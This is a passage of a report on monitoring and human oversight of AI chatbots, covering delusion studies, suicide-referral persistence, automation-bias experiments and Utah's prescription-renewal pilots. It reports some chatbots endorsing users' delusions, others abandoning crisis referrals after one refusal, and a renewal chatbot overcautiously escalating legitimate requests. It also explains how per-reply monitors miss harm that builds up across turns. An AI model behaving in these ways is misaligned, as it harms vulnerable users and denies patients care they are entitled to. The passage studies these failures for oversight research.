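The researchers also tested whether early intervention helps. They replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in the unchanged version. This is a modest improvement on a ten-point scale, though it came from changing a single message.

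### When harm builds up

Simulations can't show how real users behave over weeks of conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Some of these people came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a scientific breakthrough with its help.

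A language model read each message along with the three before it and labelled whether the message endorsed a delusion. Measured against the majority view of three human raters, it missed 18% of the chatbot messages that endorsed a delusion, and 25% of its flags were false alarms. For users' messages, the figures were 20% and 33%. The human raters agreed with each other only moderately, partly because it is hard to tell belief from fiction or a joke.

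The researchers then modelled how earlier messages affect later ones. In their model, each delusional message adds a push towards further delusion, which fades over the following turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, taking about 2.5 of its turns to fall by half. If the chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, the pushes add up and level off at about four times the push from a single message.

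If each reply scores 0.3 and the alarm threshold is 0.7, a monitor that scores replies one at a time never raises an alarm. If the monitor keeps a running total of the scores that decays by half every 2.5 replies, the total passes the threshold by the fourth reply. A running total would also raise more false alarms about long, harmless conversations, such as those with a user writing a fantasy novel.

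Mehta and colleagues call for checks across turns but did not test a monitor of either kind. They found that some messages tend to follow others, but this does not prove that the chatbot caused the delusions. The 19 people they studied also had unusually severe experiences. They warn against using their labelling system for clinical triage or automatic enforcement because it makes errors.

### After a user declines help

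A check that looks only at a chatbot's first reply can fail even in a short conversation. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a simulated user expressing suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

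Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply. The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending help after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. A monitor that checked only for an initial referral, which is roughly what California's SB 243 requires, would have passed almost all of these conversations.

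However, a chatbot can be persistent without giving good care. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply during this phase, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2% of its replies. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues leave open how often a chatbot should repeat a referral, and a monitor that rewarded repetition could favour a chatbot that keeps giving the same phone number without responding to what the user says.

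The newer chatbot gave up sooner in all five pairs of consecutive versions. Weilnhammer and colleagues, however, found that newer versions generally behaved less worryingly, except for Grok. The two studies measured different behaviour in different models, so their findings don't contradict each other. But a deployer that switches to a newer model can't assume that every kind of risk has fallen, and it needs to repeat its tests.

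The study used two language-model judges. One decided during each conversation whether a reply contained a referral, and was instructed to answer yes when unsure. The other coded the replies afterwards. The two agreed about referrals in 98.6% of cases. On a sample of 100 replies, one person agreed with 90.9% of the second judge's codes on the measures the researchers kept.

The researchers dropped measures with weaker agreement, including whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot. That may be among the most important things to detect in a crisis, but the human coder and the automated judge agreed on it only slightly better than chance. Because only one person coded the replies, the study can't show whether the judge was at fault or the definition was too vague. The chatbots also ran without the extra instructions and safety systems that companies may add to their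 consumer apps, so real users might get different replies.

### Few tests of wrong refusals

Most of this evidence concerns dangerous requests and mental health. Few public tests measure whether a monitor can spot a wrongly refused benefit, loan or refund. Airbnb's refund classifier comes closest, but it flags risky replies about cancellations and refunds in general, and the published rates don't separate wrong refusals from other problems.

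Monitors that check refund decisions should be easier to test in one respect than monitors that check whether a reply encouraged dependence, a question on which two doctors may disagree. Refund specialists who have the order and the current policy should agree that day 40 falls within 60 days. Credit and benefits decisions involve more judgement, though many errors there also concern dates, amounts and missing documents.

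Finding enough wrong refusals to test a monitor is difficult. A deployer needs around 100 of them to estimate the monitor's miss rate to within about ten percentage points. If 1% of refusals are wrong, specialists would have to check about 10,000 refusals to find that many. Creating errors on purpose takes less work. For example, a deployer can give a test copy of the chatbot an outdated policy and check whether a monitor with the current policy flags the resulting refusals. Planted errors cover only the faults people have thought of, so they can't replace a random sample of real refusals.

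## Experiments on human reviewers

Flagging the refusal to refund the coat doesn't help if the reviewer finds the refusal plausible and approves it. Experiments can measure how often reviewers approve wrong decisions, because the researchers know the right answers and control what the machine suggests. Many of the participants so far have been doctors, and none of the experiments below involved refunds.

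### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* reports a well-known 2023 experiment in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image to a standard category that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

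| Radiologists | Number | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, got over half of these cases wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

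The size of the effect may be different in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. A real tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion.

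A smaller pilot led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed a cancer in 14 cases, and the readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% alone and 39% with the tool. When the tool marked something harmless, however, they did slightly better with it than alone, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

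These readers could reject a false alarm, but the absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. Seeing the monitor's low score of 0.08 for the coat conversation could reassure a reviewer in the same way. A shop that samples unflagged conversations could hide the score until the reviewer has decided.

With catch rates this low, a decision would also need a higher chance of error before a review was worth its cost. In the earlier example, that threshold was 0.625% for a reviewer who caught 80% of errors. It rises to 1.1% for a reviewer who catches 45.5%, and to 2.5% for one who catches 19.8%.

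### Advice from language models

Language models can give arguments and citations for their answers, which might make their errors easier to check or easier to believe. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its citations. The physicians rated whether each citation supported the answer and could then change their own answers.

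With advice, the reviewers' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

For monitoring, the most relevant cases are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (64.6%). When they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not randomise how convincing the citations were, and the physicians may have been less sure on questions where the citations looked convincing. But the difference is large, and the coat refusal would also have come with a convincing citation, since the returns policy it relied on was genuine but outdated.

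The physicians also don't seem to have outperformed the model. The published rates imply that the model was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, compared with 82.6% for the physicians' final answers to all the questions. This comparison is rough, but earlier research had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which physicians working with AI did better than physicians using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Studies showing that a chatbot improves reviewers' performance therefore offer little reassurance to a deployer that hires reviewers to catch the chatbot's errors.

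Some trials have found much less automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate with AI help in 0.6% of observations and adopted an AI error in 0.2%. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its error in 12 of those, or one in ten. That is still a far better result than in the mammography experiments.

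*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers compared these physicians' notes with those of physicians working without the chatbot and found no detectable difference in diagnosis, tests, treatment or anything else they examined. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

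### Hiring and lending

Reviewers also have their own prejudices. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied how these interact with a biased AI system in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers against the clock as a proxy for job performance and decided how much borrowed money to pay back.

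The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" AI used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with a recommendation from one of the AIs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

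The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, so the warning made no measurable difference. They didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians, so their oversight did not cancel out the AI's discrimination. Neither AI much changed how strongly the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices.

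EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own summary, concludes that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" in line with their discriminatory preferences. However, the generic AI still reversed the gender bias. Deference was more obvious in a University of Washington study in which 528 people in the US screened job candidates. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, even when the bias was moderate.

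A bank whose chatbot rates loan applicants can't know in advance which of these problems it will have. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest checking employees' overrides for bias. The bank could use its decision log to compare how often employees override the chatbot for applicants with similar finances who differ in gender or nationality.

### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic chatbot

Google has tested an arrangement in which a chatbot talks to the patient and a physician later decides what to tell them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted the company's diagnostic chatbot AMIE to ask about symptoms and medical history but barred it from giving individual medical advice, including any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. A separate program checks every reply for such advice and can have the reply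 rewritten up to three times.

The chatbot then writes a structured note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees both in a "clinician cockpit", next to the full transcript, and can edit them before deciding whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. Nothing reaches the patient without the physician's approval, so this is prior review, but the physician doesn't have to be present during the conversation.

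Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants held the same consultations under the same ban. Another 20 physicians, who had more experience, acted as overseers without knowing whether a person or the chatbot had written the note. Independent physicians rated the results.

| Result | Chatbot | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
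|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct, as scored by software | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted by the overseer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Cases in which the overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The chatbot did best on most measures, but the overseers' edits made its diagnoses worse more often than better (bottom row). Of the 60 cases, edits improved the diagnosis in four and made it worse in 13. The overseers believed that about 40% of the sections they read, across all groups, needed clinically significant changes, but the independent physicians found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after editing.

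There are some innocent explanations. A good first draft leaves less room for improvement, the overseers had no special training for an unfamiliar task, and the raters may have disagreed with them about what makes a good note. The overseers did consistently correct details that the chatbot had made up, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up.

Oversight took about 40% less of a physician's time than a complete text consultation, but the consultation time came from an earlier Google study. In this study, the chatbot's notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes, probably because they were longer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

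The overseers' acceptance rate of 93.3% is a poor measure of the quality of their review, because the independent physicians thought that the overseer had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. How often physicians agree with the chatbot in Utah's prescription pilots may be a poor measure for the same reason.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers' attention may fade when errors are rare. If one refusal in 100 is wrong, a reviewer has 99 correct ones to confirm for each one to overturn. The Nottingham readers looked less intently at cancers the AI had missed, making 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second, down from 0.47 without AI. That drop is small compared with a 32-point fall in sensitivity, and the study didn't vary how often the AI was wrong. The lung pathologists resisted nine in ten AI errors even though the AI made very few. Rare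 errors may make review harder, but these experiments don't show that they make it useless.

Lack of time is an obvious possible cause. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, blames tight schedules and heavy caseloads in comments reported in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The experimental evidence is indirect, because none of the studies cited here gave one group of reviewers less time than another. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its answers become harder to verify. Extra information also takes time to read. The Nottingham readers took 25 seconds to read a mammogram with no AI marks and 34 seconds to read one with four or more.

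Some reviewers notice a problem but don't feel free to act. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They were unwilling to challenge company guidelines and wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI. The physicians in Google's study complained that the cockpit gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. These accounts, like those of the Polish job-centre advisers, are not controlled comparisons, but they describe a problem that reviewers couldn't fix by paying closer attention.

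Seeing the machine's answer first can also shape what a reviewer looks for. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw the suggestion while they judged the image. But forming a view first doesn't guarantee that a person will stick to it. Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer before seeing the model's advice, and the physicians still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong.

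### Which remedies work

There is some evidence that feedback and second readers improve accuracy. Explanations have mostly made people agree with the machine more, including when it is wrong.

The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This weakens the case for making reviewers judge before they see the machine's answer. Judging first still has the practical advantage of leaving evidence. If a reviewer receives only the order and the current policy and writes "day 40 of 60, accept", the conflict with the chatbot's refusal is on record before anyone can be persuaded by it. However, the reviewer has to redo the whole job for each case.

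Planted test cases can show how often reviewers catch errors. The 2023 mammography experiment was in effect such a test, with 12 planted errors. A shop could put 50 known wrong refusals into the review queue over several months. If the reviewers caught 30, their catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Planted cases can probably also make reviewers better, but only if reviewers are told what they missed. Walter (2023), in a policy brief, cites a study by Biermann and colleagues in which feedback improved people's performance and their ability to identify bias. Walter considers feedback most promising where the algorithm, the task and the person stay the same. Refund reviews fit those conditions fairly well, but less so if the deployer changes its chatbot every few weeks.

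A second reviewer can help if the two people make different mistakes. Vedadi and colleagues cite radiology research showing that multiple readers improve accuracy and safety but considerably increase mental effort. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors catch 84% together if their failures are independent. But if the same persuasive citation misleads both, the second reviewer will miss the same error as the first. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's decision or, ideally, the chatbot's.

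Explanations have the most evidence against them. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors. The Joint Research Centre showed its participants how each of an applicant's characteristics, including gender and nationality, had affected the grade, and the generic AI still led them to discriminate. A source that the reviewer can check independently may be more useful than an explanation, provided somebody checks it. In the coat example, the reviewer would open the current returns policy rather than the one the chatbot cited.

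Training remains largely untested as a defence against wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, based on other recent work, that physicians may benefit more from a language model if they have been trained in how AI works. But resisting bad advice is a different skill from benefiting from good advice. Dratsch has proposed teaching users how the system reasons, showing them how confident it is, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, none of which the mammography experiment tested.

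### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Many allow a government to use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person oversees it. But Green argues that most research suggests people can't do this reliably. He says the requirement therefore gives a false sense of security, because it answers the public's objections to a faulty system without fixing it. It also lets the agency and the software company blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

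He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review this justification, and the system would need approval through a democratic process before the agency could use it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, or that they should never use them.

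The usual reply is that human review can succeed if it is well designed. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that each high-risk use of AI needs a test of whether people can benefit from good advice and correct or ignore bad advice. The results from the lung pathologists suggest that some teams would pass. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study would have failed, and their employers would have found out before any real applicant was affected.

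The two sides nearly agree on testing, since Green also demands evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it. They differ more over what a good test result would justify. Suppose a welfare office uses a chatbot to guess from how people speak whether they are lying, and its case workers catch 90% of the wrong guesses. Green would still object if the office should not be judging claimants this way, even if the case workers caught every wrong guess. His claim that oversight rules encourage governments to adopt such systems is harder to assess, because none of these experiments studied how agencies decide what to buy.

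The objection is weaker for a returns chatbot. Few customers would mind a machine applying a 60-day limit, as long as it was the right limit. The important measure here is how many wrong refusals the reviewers catch, and the shop can test this with planted cases before it advertises that a person checks its chatbot's decisions.

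## Field pilots: Utah's prescription chatbots

Since around the start of 2026, a chatbot made by Doctronic has handled patients' requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. Unlike the planted errors in experiments with radiologists, its mistakes can harm patients. In the first months, a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Under Doctronic's agreement with the state, physicians will later check renewals only after the chatbot has issued them, and eventually they will check only a sample.

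Utah ordinarily requires a licence to practise medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) can set such a rule aside for one company for a limited time, which it calls regulatory mitigation. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* has signatures from all three parties, dated 23 and 24 October 2025, despite being titled a draft.

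The state's licensing division promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreed process. Patients can still sue. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026 unless the Office granted the one extension allowed, of up to 12 months. Utah can't waive federal law, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

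### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient wants another 90 days of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Doctronic must first tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain to the state. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. Then she photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the name, drug and dose. If the software can't read the prescription or match the name to hers, the chatbot says it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. The plan doesn't send her to a physician at this point, although she may ask for one at any stage.

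Next, Doctronic checks Surescripts, a US network with records of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot works through an eight-part assessment:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and way of taking it
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. any new side effects
5. interactions with her other medicines and supplements
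6. recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests she needs
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

Most of this information comes from the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that pharmacy records don't reliably contain laboratory results, blood-pressure trends or hospital discharge notes. A patient who doesn't know her kidneys have deteriorated could give reassuring answers to all eight parts.

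The chatbot then applies clinical guidelines to either escalate the case or approve a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The pharmacist sees that an AI system generated the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Part 3B of Schedule B, the safety plan attached to the agreement, also requires automatic escalation when a case is too complex, information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests complications from the medicine. Medical Economics (2026) mentions concerning symptoms and possible drug interactions as triggers. The plan refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity without giving their values. It also provides for a log of every decision point and a language-model judge that reviews every conversation, but sets no minimum accuracy for the judge.

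Doctronic's list covers about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to the Office's memorandum, it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and pain management are also excluded, although ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list.

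### How review declines

Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class in advance. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also gives 250 renewals per drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%.

Part 3C of Schedule B of the signed agreement requires prior review for "the first 250 patients processed through the system", regardless of which medication they take. Healthesystems describes the requirement the same way.

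Doctronic's list sorts drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 reviews per class would require at least 2,250 reviews. By contrast, 250 patients spread across about 190 drugs average only 1.3 patients per drug. Some patients will renew several prescriptions, so physicians will review more than 250 decisions, but many drugs may still get one review or none before the second phase.

The sources similarly disagree about the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. Under part 3C, physicians must review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, after the chatbot has issued the renewals. Review falls to 5–10% of renewals each month only in the third phase, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the second phase could still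 change, but the 10% figure fits the third phase much better.

Suppose the chatbot issues 1,000 renewals a month in the third phase and ten are wrong. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance. If only one of the 1,000 is wrong, the chances fall to 5% and 10%. Even when the sample includes an error, the physician has to recognise it.

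Schedule B lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and, from the second phase, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. It sets no required figures for these measures. In a letter of April 2026, the state said the pilot must show "consistent safety" before it leaves the first phase. The Office can therefore use its judgement, but nobody outside it can tell whether an agreement rate of 91% counts as a pass.

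The plan also includes an annual review of clinical outcomes in the third phase. The initial agreement lasted only 12 months, and the first phase alone took at least five.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months, when physicians had to approve every renewal in advance. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed that 9%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the first or second physician found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

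For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| Chatbot's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second agreed with the chatbot | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Escalation justified | 193 |
| | Escalation overcautious | 87 |

Without the physicians, the chatbot would have issued all 720 renewals, including 22 that neither physician was ready to approve on the available information. Those 22 might not have been harmful, since a missing blood test, for example, could turn out to be normal.

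The published accounts also don't show how many real cases the percentages are based on. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving a number, and neither TechTarget nor Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which reproduces part of the state's data sheet, gives one. The pilot was still in its first phase, so the figures may cover no more than about 250 patients. If they came from 250 requests, the 22 in the table would represent five or six real cases. With five such cases among 180 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

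When the chatbot declined to recommend a renewal without further information, Doctronic arranged a telehealth appointment. The reviewing physician thought this caution was excessive for 87 of every 1,000 requests. The Office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce this. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

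Tuning would help patients if the chatbot could distinguish the 87 from the 193 whose escalation was justified. If it can't, a more permissive setting will also let through cases that a physician should see. Any such change also weakens the evidence from earlier reviews, because physicians checked the chatbot's decisions under the old settings. TechTarget quotes a related warning from Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at first.

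### How much agreement proves

The physicians who reviewed the chatbot's decisions worked for Doctronic, which needed high agreement rates to move to the next phase. They may still have been scrupulous. The state has started an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party validate the company's data.

The 97% figure is also generous because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the standard required both physicians to agree, the rate could not exceed 91%.

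The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, claims that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this because they include no second opinions on the renewals that the first physician approved.

Even complete agreement would leave two problems. The physicians judged renewals using the information the chatbot had gathered, so they could miss anything it failed to ask about. They were also checking an existing recommendation, which invites automation bias. The overseers in Google's study accepted nearly all the diagnostic chatbot's messages, although their editing was often inadequate.

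Agreement between the chatbot and physicians also doesn't measure patients' health. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded the disagreements between its chatbot and its physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm that it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who feels faint on the wrong dose may call her own doctor, who may never contact the company.

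Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

A first phase with no dangerous errors would prove little. If 250 patients make one request each, the chatbot would recommend about 180 renewals at the reported rate. If physicians find no dangerous errors among them, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.7%, by the rule of three. If there are still none after the next 1,000 patients, with a total of about 900 renewals, that limit would fall to 0.33%.

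These limits describe the average renewal. If only ten of the first 180 renewals are for blood thinners, ten clean reviews are still consistent with a dangerous-error rate of up to 26% for those drugs. An overall average is least useful for these renewals because an error with a blood thinner can cause severe bleeding.

The benefits are uncertain too. Doctronic justifies the pilot by saying that people go without medicine when they can't get a renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles to getting a prescription, including cost and a lack of refills, and a chatbot can remove only some of these. The Office said on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures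 for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

The published results don't compare the chatbot's renewals with ordinary ones, which would be the most helpful comparison. The chatbot's record would look respectable if a second physician would also question 30 of every 1,000 renewals from a busy clinic, but poor if the physician would question only three.

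### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state's licensing division, recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In its view, each refill requires a clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that judgement could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

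The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Office and the licensing division wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the Board to review the data with them, and the Office later formed a joint working group with the Board.

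This reply works for the first phase, but the dispute is largely about what comes after it. The American College of Physicians acknowledged that physicians were still reviewing renewals but objected to the goal of letting them proceed without prior approval. It argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review in such pilots becomes episodic rather than continuous.

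The state's better argument is that ordinary practice often falls short of the careful reassessment the Board describes. According to the memorandum, primary care clinicians often approve refills from a queue with limited individual review. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation, and telehealth companies routinely renew prescriptions without a patient's earlier records.

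But the memorandum also concedes that these comparisons are incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them. Records over time are most informative for chronic disease, which most of Doctronic's drugs treat.

The Office therefore considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record or hold a free telehealth appointment before renewing a prescription. It recommended a softer rule: the company must encourage patients to accept one of these on their first or second visit, and record their reasons if they decline. A strict rule would exclude some of the people the pilot is supposed to help. The memorandum includes an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

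Part of the reasoning for the softer rule is weak. The Office argues that full records would add little because the list already excludes the drugs most sensitive to recent test results. Yet the same memorandum proposes extra checks for several drugs on the list. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. Those on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would need current laboratory results, questions about bleeding before each refill, and regular physician visits. The memorandum also proposes requiring physician visits for long-term users of the steroid prednisone and removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

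Criticism from outside the pilot had some effect on these changes, since the Office says that members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised the concerns. According to the slides for the Board, the state removed one drug, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) says it removed two.

The two sides also had to deal with liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient's cap would almost always be $200. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions, and the slides list updated terms as an improvement to the pilot. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, which holds its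 AI to the same standard as a physician.

### Nolla and the newer pilots

Doctronic's chatbot can only continue a treatment that a clinician has chosen. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been allowed to start a new treatment. Adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne photograph their face and enter their medical history. The software grades the acne and selects from eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes oral medicines, severe acne, and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

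Accounts of the review schedule also differ. HealthDay reports that physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10% once a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews for 500 patients in the second stage, followed by a weekly sample. The patient numbers may describe the same plan if the 500 includes the first 100 patients. The differences in review frequency are harder to reconcile. Under weekly review, a patient could use an unsuitable cream for several days before a physician saw the prescription.

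| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renew an existing prescription | Issue a first prescription |
| Medicines | About 190 | 8 |
| Prior review of every prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
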